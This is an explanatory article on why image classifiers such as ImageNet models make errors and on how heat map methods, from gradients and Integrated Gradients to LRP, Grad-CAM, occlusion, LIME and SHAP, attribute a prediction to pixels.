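# Explaining image classifier errors when explanations conflict

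## What makes an image classifier wrong, and what could an explanation show?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "hummingbird", "pier" or "tiger". Most are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled pictures. The best-known collection of labelled pictures is ImageNet-1k (2012), which has 1,000 classes, over a million training images and 50,000 validation images for comparing models. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, ran ten models on the validation images that show at least one ImageNet object. The best model, EVA-02, matched the original label 91.3% of the time. The remaining disagreements have several unrelated causes, and people turn to explanations because they can seldom identify the cause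 from the wrong class name alone.

### From pixels to a prediction

A picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each layer of the network combines the numbers from the layer before into new ones. By the last layer but one, the picture has become a list of features, often a couple of thousand numbers, each of which tends to be high when some visual pattern is present. The final layer turns these features into one number per class, the class score or logit. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of class *k* for a picture *x* as

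$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

where φ_j(x) is the value of feature *j*, w_kj is the weight that ties feature *j* to class *k*, and b_k is a constant for the class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities: it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the prediction is simply the class with the highest one.

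An image classifier makes an error when it scores a wrong class above the right one. This happens either because something in the picture raised the wrong class's score, or because something that would have raised the right class's score was missing or the classifier didn't use it. An explanation of the wrong class's score alone doesn't show why the right class scored lower.

During training, an optimisation procedure compares the network's output with the label of each training picture and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. The procedure doesn't specify which features should count towards a class, so the network can use any feature that helps to reproduce the labels.

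Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides filters a few pixels wide across the picture. Its early layers respond to edges and colours, and its later layers respond to larger patterns built from them. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and combines information between all of them using an operation called attention, so distant regions can influence each other from the first layer. The common model ViT-B/16 divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, so explanations of it may score whole patches instead of pixels, as in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026).

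### Where errors arise

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts classifier faults into those that arise in the training data, in the model, or in the image being classified. This is a useful framework, but it omits two common sources of error, classes that look alike and images with incorrect reference labels.

A network can make errors because it learned a spurious cue from its training data, meaning a feature that often appears with a label but has no real connection to the class. Neuhaus and colleagues found that bird feeders are such a cue for the class "hummingbird", where 15% of the training images show a feeder and another 15% show part of one. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is a separate class. Delzer and Bender (2026),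 in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a more worrying case, in which a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers specific to each hospital. These markers correlated with how common pneumonia was at the hospital but were unrelated to the lungs in the image.

Backgrounds still cause errors in recent networks. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted the same cut-out objects onto different backgrounds and compared accuracy with that on flat grey. Averaged over 20 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on airplanes fell by 4 percentage points on clouds and 51 on buildings. Accuracy on trucks fell by 21 points on sea, while accuracy on dogs fell by at most about 2 points on any background tested. Sky and clouds gave airplanes no advantage over grey, so buildings probably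 cause errors by raising the scores of other classes, although flat grey may resemble an overcast sky.

The labels in the training data can also be wrong. ImageNet has a class "tiger cat", meant for striped domestic cats, and a separate class "tiger". In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) classified the "tiger cat" training images with OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. It assigned 23.8% of them to "tiger", which the researchers take as an estimate of the share of real tigers in the class. A classifier that outputs "tiger cat" for a photograph of a tiger may therefore have reproduced its training labels accurately.

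Sometimes the weights are at fault even though the training data and the picture are fine. A software bug may reset some weights to random starting values. In the formula above, replacing the w_kj with random numbers would leave the features intact but add them up arbitrarily. Adebayo and colleagues did this to the top layer of a dog-breed classifier. The classifier then assigned dogs to the wrong breeds, and test users rejected it because of those labels. Smaller damage is harder to notice. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists faults such as noise written over eight rows of a weight table, or a reset of the stored averages that a network uses to rescale its intermediate values. A network with such a fault still runs and produces plausible outputs, but its accuracy may drop by a few points or collapse.

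A classifier may be wrong because its input image was prepared incorrectly. If a program passes on colours in the order blue, green, red to a network that expects red, green, blue, a ripe orange becomes a bright blue ball. *ML-EXray* (2021) reported accuracy losses of 21–39% from a 90-degree rotation and up to 20% from wrongly scaled pixel values. Li, Cai and their co-workers still count reversed colours and rotated pictures among the faults that occur when engineers move a model to a new system. They also show algebraically that you can't always tell an input fault from a model fault by looking at outputs, because reordering the colours has the same effect as a matching reordering of the first layer's weights.

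A picture can also be undamaged but unfamiliar to the classifier. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph of a chinchilla, an animal for which ImageNet has no class. The network labelled it "hamster", which is about the closest class available.

Classes that look alike cause errors even when the pipeline has no fault. The same team describes a kuvasz that was classified as a Great Pyrenees; both breeds are large and white. Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, trained six convolutional networks on small pictures in ten classes. All six confused cats with dogs and cars with trucks, in both directions, as one would expect if the resemblance lies in the classes and does not depend on the network.

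Other errors come from the labels. Volkov and colleagues show a validation image labelled "pier" that actually shows a suspension bridge. They relabelled the whole validation set and estimated that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. Of all the images, 33.3% contain objects from several classes, and an incomplete label can make a correct output count as an error. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of an ox in front of a barn and a fence, for which only "ox" counts as correct, although barn and fence are also ImageNet classes.

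How much each source contributes depends on the model and on who sorts the errors. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five reviewers examine all 676 apparent errors that a large vision transformer made on 20,000 validation images. The panel judged the output correct or unclear, or the label faulty, in 298 cases. It attributed 64.0% of the 378 real errors to similar classes, 14.3% to objects outside the list of classes, 13.8% to misleading context and 7.9% to atypical examples of a class. Peychev and colleagues later automated the sorting and applied it to 962 models. The share of severe errors, those that fit none of the categories, shrank as accuracy rose.

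These percentages need some care because the panel worked only from the picture, the labels and the output. When a network outputs "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer, context is a reasonable guess at the cause, but the panel did not check what inside the network had raised the score. Similarly, a person could attribute the tiger labelled "tiger cat" to the resemblance between striped cats and never suspect the training labels.

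### Three questions about one wrong answer

When a classifier labels a picture of a feeder with no bird "hummingbird", someone investigating the error may want to know which part of the picture raised the "hummingbird" score, why training tied that part to hummingbirds, or what edit to the picture would have changed the label.

An attribution map, or heat map, scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to one output of the classifier, so it directly addresses which part of the image mattered. A good map of this error would have high scores on the feeder and low scores elsewhere.

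The network learned to use the feeder because of its training data, which are not normally used to calculate a map. Two training histories that ended in the same weights would therefore produce the same map. Neuhaus and colleagues could explain why the network had learned to use the feeder only because they went back to the training images and found feeders there.

Finding out what would have changed a classifier's output requires testing it on at least one more picture. Bennett and Min studied two photographs of ships that a convolutional network had labeled "plane". The heat maps had their highest scores on the background. They blacked out boxes around the top 5% of pixels, except those on the ship, and the network then labeled both pictures "ship". The heat maps had suggested which areas to change, but testing the altered pictures was necessary to see whether the output would change. Two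 pictures are too few to show how often this works, and black boxes are themselves an unusual input. Some heat map methods do cover parts of the picture internally, but they reduce the results to one score per region, which does not show how other content in that region would have affected the output.

Some faults can't be usefully traced to a part of the image. Swapping the red and blue channels affects every pixel equally, so no region stands out as the cause. A map for the suspension bridge might highlight the right cables even though the error is in the label.

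Heat maps and altered pictures are local explanations, which concern a single prediction. A global explanation describes a network's behaviour over many pictures, such as how strongly the score for "zebra" depends on stripes in general. Delzer and Bender also describe a method that combines the two levels by grouping the heat maps of many pictures to find recurring strategies. All of these explanations are usually post hoc, meaning that people compute them from a finished model without changing how the model classifies pictures. The many methods for computing them can give conflicting results for the same picture.

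### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that choosing the explanation that looks most reasonable confuses plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees, so an explanation can be partly right about a model.

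For a wrong prediction, the two properties can conflict sharply. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a small coloured square in the upper left corner, whose colour usually corresponded to the type of garment. Networks trained on these pictures learned to depend on the square. If such a network receives a shirt with the colour that usually accompanied bags and outputs "bag", a faithful map would show a bright spot in an empty corner and almost nothing on the shirt. The map would look broken to someone who does not know about the squares, but it identifies the cause of the error.

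Conversely, an explanation can trace the main object well and still be unfaithful to the classifier. Guided backpropagation, for example, tends to produce heat maps with crisp outlines of the main object. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps hardly changed when they replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random ones, erasing everything the layers had learned about turning visual patterns into a class. A map that barely depends on those layers cannot faithfully explain why the network chose one class over another.

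Dembinsky and colleagues show that training can widen the gap between a network's heat maps and its behaviour. They rewarded networks for heat maps that concentrate on the garment. The share of the map's total score that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned cues rose by at most 1.6 points. In one setting, the square's colour matched the garment in 95% of the training pictures, and the researchers combined this reward with training on altered pictures. The network came to depend more on the garment, but its maps shifted towards the garment further than its behaviour did. Although the maps lay much more on the garment, they scored worse across explanation methods on a faithfulness test, which alters pixels in the order of their scores and records how the output responds.

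## How do heat map methods decide which pixels mattered?

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a classifier 150,528 numbers, and a heat map divides the credit for one class score among them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many divisions fit a single output, so every method must add assumptions. Some methods measure how steeply the score changes with each number, some pass the score backwards through the network using special rules, and others cover parts of the picture and record how the score changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a map has meaning only relative to such assumptions, and that researchers should report them with the map.

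The user also has to choose which output to explain. For the picture of bees on a feeder that a classifier labelled "hummingbird", the obvious choice is the "hummingbird" score. A map of the probability is harder to interpret, because a pixel can raise the probability just by lowering the score for "bee". To see why "hummingbird" scored higher than "bee", the user can compare maps for the two classes. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) did this for pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, by scaling the two maps to the same range and subtracting one from the other.

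### Slopes of the class score

The simplest map comes from treating the network as if it were linear. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to deep networks by approximating the score near one particular picture:

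$$f_c(x) \approx \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Here f_c is the score of class *c*, x_i is one colour value of one pixel, and w_i is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when x_i changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one pass from the score back to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of the layers along the way. Each pixel has three gradients, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. In the resulting map, bright dots tend to gather around the object, with many stray dots elsewhere.

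Taking the absolute values of gradients hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score, but Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave clearer maps on ImageNet. They suggest that the sign depends on context in ImageNet images, since a ball has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background.

A more serious problem is that gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *x*, the only input, is entirely responsible for the output. Because of this effect, called saturation,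 a feeder could have raised the "hummingbird" score as far as it can and still receive almost no credit.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient by the pixel value, giving x_i · ∂f_c/∂x_i. In a linear model, this is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that in a deep network it is a rough estimate of how much the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero. The method still takes only one backward pass, and the maps look sharper. Some of that sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even where the gradients have none. Pixels with the value zero always get zero in the map, so if zero means black, the map can never highlight a black ball, however much the classifier depends on it.

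**SmoothGrad** addresses the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradients of one pixel between two pictures that look identical to a person and found that they fluctuated strongly. They therefore add random noise to the picture several times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy and average the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_m), \qquad \epsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

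M_c is the gradient map, *n* is the number of copies and σ is the strength of the noise. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well for their ImageNet network. The maps changed little beyond 50 copies, so a typical map takes about 50 backward passes. The researchers judged the results by eye, which can show that the maps are more coherent but not that they are more faithful.

Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients in SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier, but averaging absolute values does not. The added noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range, producing inputs unlike any the network has handled. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these samples as a source of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps, and puts its share as high as 12.6%.

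The colour scale also affects how the map looks. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so without a cap the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by measuring slopes along a whole series of pictures. The series starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information, and fades gradually into the real picture. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of input *i* as

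$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 (only the baseline) to 1 (the full picture). The integral is the average gradient over the series, and the factor in front is the distance between the pixel's value in the picture and its value in the baseline. For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

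This agreement holds in general. At each small step, the change in the score is the sum over all inputs of the gradient times the distance moved. Adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x')$$

a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, at the cost of one gradient computation per step. They advise users to compare the two numbers and add steps if they differ.

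Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the pixels, because every route from the baseline to the picture gives the same total and different routes can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it treats two inputs alike if they have the same values and play the same role in the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four replacements, each of which identifies the method uniquely within a class of alternatives. These proofs make Integrated Gradients a principled way to divide a change in score, but they do not determine which baseline to use.

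The original recommendation is a baseline with a near-zero score and no visible content, such as a black picture. A low score isn't enough by itself, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and traces of that alteration would then appear in the map. A picture of random noise also has no content, though Sundararajan and colleagues say black may give cleaner edges.

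Any fixed baseline can miss pixels that matter, because the factor (x_i − x′_i) makes the score zero wherever the picture matches the baseline. With a black baseline, the black parts of a feeder get no credit, even if the network relies on them. The same happens to grey pixels with a uniform grey baseline, and to smooth areas that blurring leaves unchanged when the baseline is a blurred copy of the picture. Expected Gradients reduces the problem by averaging over many baselines drawn from the training images. This requires more computation or leaves more random variation in the scores, and it compares the picture with typical pictures instead of with black.

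Sarpong and Commey describe other variants that change the path. Guided Integrated Gradients adapts the path to the gradients along it, and Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred picture and sharpens it step by step. XRAI keeps the original calculation but averages the scores within each image region, so its maps show patches instead of dots.

Integrated Gradients maps are usually fine-grained and signed. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs. The strongest scores fell on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside. They took this to mean that the network focuses on lesion boundaries. A map of absolute values would have hidden the difference in sign.

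### Backward passes with other rules

Guided backpropagation changes what happens at each ReLU during the backward pass. Let *x* be the number that entered the ReLU when the network classified the picture, and let *R* be the signal that now arrives from the layer above. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the rules for the ordinary gradient and two modified versions:

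- **Ordinary gradient:** pass *R* on if *x* is positive, otherwise pass on zero.
- **Deconvnet:** pass *R* on if *R* is positive, whatever *x* was.
- **Guided backpropagation:** pass *R* on only if both *x* and *R* are positive.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced the guided version to get sharper pictures of what activates a unit deep inside a network. Blocking negative signals removes the influence of neurons that lower the unit's activity, so the result is no longer a true gradient and cannot show evidence against a class. The method needs one backward pass. Its maps are the sharpest of the gradient methods, but Smilkov and colleagues found that they often failed on pictures with uniform backgrounds and were the weakest at telling two classes apart. The test by Adebayo and colleagues showed that the sharpness of these maps does not indicate faithfulness.

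Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the class score. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\, R_j$$

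In this formula, a_i is the activity of neuron *i*, w_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron *j* in the layer above, and R_j is the relevance of neuron *j*. Suppose neuron *j* has a relevance of 3 and received contributions of 4, 3 and −1, which add up to 6. It passes down half of each contribution (2, 1.5 and −0.5), and these add up to its relevance of 3. Because each layer keeps the total the same, the pixel scores add up to the class score.

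The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, a relevance of 1 would become 50 and −49. The ε-rule prevents this by moving the denominator slightly away from zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied LRP to microscope images of tissue. It used the ε-rule in the final layers and, in the convolutional layers, a rule that separates positive from negative contributions. Its maps show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue, pixel by pixel.

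Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that several rules can satisfy, so it is a family of methods. Each takes about one backward pass. Wang and colleagues note that, ignoring the stabilising term, the ε-rule amounts to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. According to Sarpong and Commey, this equivalence requires a ReLU network without constant terms and the same rule in every layer. Where the equivalence holds, LRP has the same difficulty with zero-valued pixels as gradient times input.

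Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The method runs the network on the real picture and on a reference picture, or baseline, then distributes the differences in activity from layer to layer in a single backward pass. A neuron on a flat stretch of its activation function has zero gradient, but its activity may still differ from the reference, so DeepLIFT can credit inputs that plain gradients miss.

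A drawback of such rules is that the map can depend on how a network carries out a calculation as well as on the result. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input, and showed that LRP and DeepLIFT assign different credit in each. Neither method is therefore independent of such details in general, though Sarpong and Commey list both as independent under certain rules and architectures. Plain and integrated gradients always assign the same credit in networks that give the same output for every input.

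### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM works near the end of a convolutional network, where the picture has become a stack of small grids. Each grid, called a channel, records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Many networks that take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels finish with grids of 7 by 7.

The method is easiest to derive for a network that averages each channel over all positions and feeds the averages into the final layer. These averages are the features φ_j in the score formula given earlier. Writing A_p^j for the activity of channel *j* at position *p*, and *Z* for the number of positions, the class score is

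$$f_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p A^j_p = b_c + \sum_p \Big(\sum_j \frac{w_{cj}}{Z}\, A^j_p\Big)$$

The second form only reorders the sums, but the part in brackets now shows what each position adds to the score. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), uses these bracketed values directly. CAM needs the weights w_cj, so it works only if the network has this final stage.

Grad-CAM recovers the weights from gradients, so it also works on other convolutional networks. It has four steps:

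1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every A_p^j.
2. Average the gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel, $\alpha_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \partial f_c / \partial A^j_p$.
3. Add up the channels with these weights and keep only the positive part, $L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_j \alpha_j A^j_p\big)$.
4. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the picture.

In the simple network above, every gradient for channel *j* equals w_cj/Z, so the weighted sum matches the bracket exactly. If two channels have weights 2 and −1, a position with activities 3 and 1 scores 5. A position with activities 0 and 4 scores −4, which step 3 replaces with zero, so the final map shows nothing that counted against the class.

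Grad-CAM maps are blurry because the last step stretches 49 numbers over 50,176 pixels. Each number covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and interpolation smooths the borders between squares. In the picture of bees on the feeder, a map might show a warm patch over the feeder without showing whether the feeder or a bee raised the score. The location is also less certain than it looks, because each position in the last grid depends on an area of the picture much larger than its own square.

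In networks with further layers after the last grid, the same channel may raise the score at one position and lower it at another. Averaging the gradients erases this difference. HiResCAM, one of several variants that Sarpong and Commey review, instead multiplies gradients and activities position by position. LayerCAM also uses earlier layers, which have finer grids. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It masks the picture with each channel in turn and records the class score, which takes one forward pass per channel. Eigen-CAM maps the dominant pattern across channels and doesn't use the class, so it produces the same map for "hummingbird" and "bee" and can't explain why one scored higher than the other.

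Plain Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which makes it about as cheap as a gradient map.

### Covering parts of the picture

Perturbation methods change the picture, run the classifier again and compare the scores. They need no gradients, so they also work on a model that is available only through an online service.

**Occlusion** slides a patch of uniform colour over the picture. Sarpong and Commey credit it to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The score for a patch *P* is the fall in the class score when the patch is covered:

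$$\phi_P = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with } P \text{ replaced})$$

An occlusion patch of 32 by 32 pixels that moves 16 pixels at a time has 169 positions in a 224 by 224 picture, so the map takes 169 forward passes and is about as detailed as a 13 by 13 grid. Occlusion can miss a cue that appears twice. If a picture shows two feeders and either is enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird", covering one barely changes the output, so both get low scores.

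**RISE** covers many places at once. It generates *N* random masks, each of which leaves a pixel visible with probability *p*, and gives each pixel the average class score over the masks that left it visible:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N p}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot z^{(n)})\, z^{(n)}_i$$

The mask value z_i is 1 if pixel *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If scores tend to be high when the feeder is visible, its pixels end up above the average. An irrelevant pixel ends up near the average, which is usually not zero, so only differences within the map are informative. RISE typically needs thousands of forward passes, although they can run in parallel. Its maps look like smooth patches of light with some random unevenness.

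**LIME** starts by dividing the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then hides random sets of superpixels, records the class score each time and fits a simple linear model to the results:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\Big(f_c(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

Here z_i is 1 if superpixel *i* is visible, x_z is the partly hidden picture, and π_x(z) is a weight that makes pictures closer to the original count more. Ω is a penalty on explanations that use many superpixels. The fitted φ_i are the scores. A φ_i of 2 means that, according to the linear model, showing superpixel *i* raises the class score by about 2 on average. The map consists of patches whose sharp borders come from the segmentation program, not the classifier. Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same picture can differ.

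**SHAP** replaces LIME's freely chosen weights with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are usually superpixels, and v(S) is the class score when only the set *S* is visible. With *d* superpixels, the credit for superpixel *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

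The bracket is the gain from adding *i* to a set of visible superpixels. The fraction is the probability that exactly this set comes before *i* when the superpixels appear in random order. Suppose a picture has two parts, a feeder and foliage, and the "hummingbird" score is 1 with both hidden, 5 with only the feeder visible, 2 with only the foliage visible, and 8 with both visible. The feeder adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. The foliage adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The two values add up to 7, the full rise in the score. Occlusion would use only the gains with everything else visible, which are 6 and 3. These add up to 9, which is too much, because occlusion counts the joint effect of the two parts twice.

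Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every possible set of superpixels, about a million pictures for 20 superpixels, so programs use samples. One approach reveals the superpixels one at a time in a random order, credits each with the resulting change in score, and averages over many orders. For 50 superpixels and 200 orders, this takes about 10,000 forward passes, and halving the typical error takes four times as many. KernelSHAP instead fits LIME's linear model without a penalty, with weights chosen so that fitting it to every possible set would give the exact Shapley values. Treating single pixels as players is rarely practical because even one order for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network, as Sundararajan and colleagues calculate. GradientSHAP reduces the computation for models with accessible gradients by averaging Integrated Gradients over many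 baselines.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) uses Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each region when masks change many regions at random. Sampling the masks in an evenly spread sequence halved the computing time compared with the best earlier methods.

All of these methods must replace the hidden parts with something, so they also need a baseline, in this case the fill colour. Black, grey and blurred fills remove different information, and each can create shapes that were not in the classifier's training data. A drop in the score may then be due as much to these unfamiliar shapes as to the missing content. Some methods reduce this risk by filling the gap with plausible content from a generative model, but this makes them depend on a second model.

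*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent method, SEAMS, which searches directly for a mask that keeps a small region sufficient to preserve a chosen output. It replaces the rest of the picture with a mixture of a blurred and a strongly distorted copy of the same picture. Over 2,000 steps, it adjusts the mask to keep the output close to the original while penalising large masks. The resulting mask is almost black and white, with a clear boundary between kept and discarded pixels. For the two feeders, the mask could keep just one, because one is enough. A bright area therefore marks part of a sufficient region, whereas in an occlusion map it marks content whose loss lowers the score. The team also found that different architectures often relied on different sufficient regions, even when the masks preserved their outputs about equally well.

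### Vision transformers

A vision transformer's attention weights can be displayed as a heat map, but they may not show which patches mattered. ViT-B/16 represents each of an image's 196 patches as a token, a list of numbers, and adds a class token from which the final layer computes the scores. Each attention layer updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The heat map displays the weights between the class token and the patches.

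Attention weights show how much information the network mixed in from each patch, but not how that information affected a class score. An attention weight can't be negative, so a patch that lowered the "hummingbird" score may look as important as one that raised it. The weights are also the same for every class. In later layers, each token also contains information from patches other than its own.

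*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments in which Jain and colleagues drastically changed the attention weights in language models with almost no effect on the output. Very different weights were therefore compatible with nearly the same prediction. Other researchers replied that an explanation can be plausible without being unique. Attention maps remain a common debugging tool.

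**Attention rollout** deals with the mixing by following information through all the layers. If the class token takes half of its information from token 5, and token 5 took 40% of its own from patch 9 in the layer below, then this route carries 20% from patch 9 to the class token. Matrix multiplication adds up all such routes:

$$\tilde{A} = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big)$$

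A^(ℓ) contains the attention weights of layer ℓ, usually averaged over the parallel attention operations. The identity matrix *I* represents the skip connection, which carries each token's old content past the attention step. Rollout takes one forward pass and produces a 14 by 14 grid of scores, which is then enlarged like a Grad-CAM map. Mondal and Jagtap criticise rollout for ignoring skip connections and non-linear steps. The formula does include skip connections, but it assumes that they always carry exactly half of the information. More importantly for explaining errors, rollout produces a single map for all classes.

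**Relevance propagation for transformers**, which Chefer and colleagues developed, starts from one chosen class score and passes relevance backwards as LRP does, with rules adapted to attention and skip connections. At each attention layer, it multiplies the relevance of every attention weight by the gradient of the class score and keeps the positive part. It then combines the layers much as rollout does. Mondal and Jagtap report that, in a picture with two dogs of different classes, the method isolated the dog that belonged to the chosen class, while rollout and Grad-CAM highlighted both or spread into the background. This was a comparison by eye on selected pictures. The method takes about one forward and one backward pass but needs access to the network's internal operations.

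Gradient and perturbation methods also run on transformers without changing their formulas. Using Grad-CAM requires choosing which layer's tokens to treat as a grid.

### Current methods and their settings

Most of these methods are old, but researchers still use them. Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) name plain gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP as the representative gradient methods. They also list Grad-CAM and its relatives, and perturbation methods such as RISE. Sarpong and Commey's survey from the same year covers the same core methods and adds LIME and SHAP. Newer methods such as SEAMS and DAVE, which was designed for vision transformers, have not replaced them. Such lists reflect what researchers study and compare, which may differ from what engineers use. The survey's searches ended in April 2025, so it is a weak guide to the newest methods.

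| Method | What a score measures | What it needs from the model | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Change in the class score for a tiny change in a pixel | Gradients; one backward pass | Signed or absolute values; how to combine colours |
| Gradient times input | Estimated effect of setting a pixel to zero | Gradients; one backward pass | Which colour counts as zero |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies | Gradients; about 50 backward passes | Noise strength; number of copies; signed or absolute values |
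| Integrated Gradients | Share of the score change from baseline to picture | Gradients; 20–300 backward passes | Baseline; path; number of steps |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive signals traced back to the pixels; not a true gradient | Access to every ReLU; one backward pass | Which ReLUs to modify |
| LRP | Share of the class score, passed down layer by layer | Access to all layers; one backward pass | Rule for each layer; size of ε |
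| DeepLIFT | Share of the score change from a reference picture | Access to all layers; one backward pass | Reference picture; rule for non-linear steps |
| Grad-CAM | Positive contribution of a position in an inner grid | One layer's activity and gradients | Layer; method of enlargement |
| Occlusion | Fall in the score when a patch is covered | Outputs only; often hundreds of runs | Patch size; step; fill |
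| RISE | Average score when a pixel is visible | Outputs only; thousands of runs | Number and coarseness of masks; share visible; fill |
| LIME | Weight of a superpixel in a local linear fit | Outputs only; one run per sample | Superpixels; fill; closeness weights; penalty; number of samples |
| SHAP with sampling | Average gain from revealing a superpixel | Outputs only; often thousands of runs | Superpixels; fill; number of samples |
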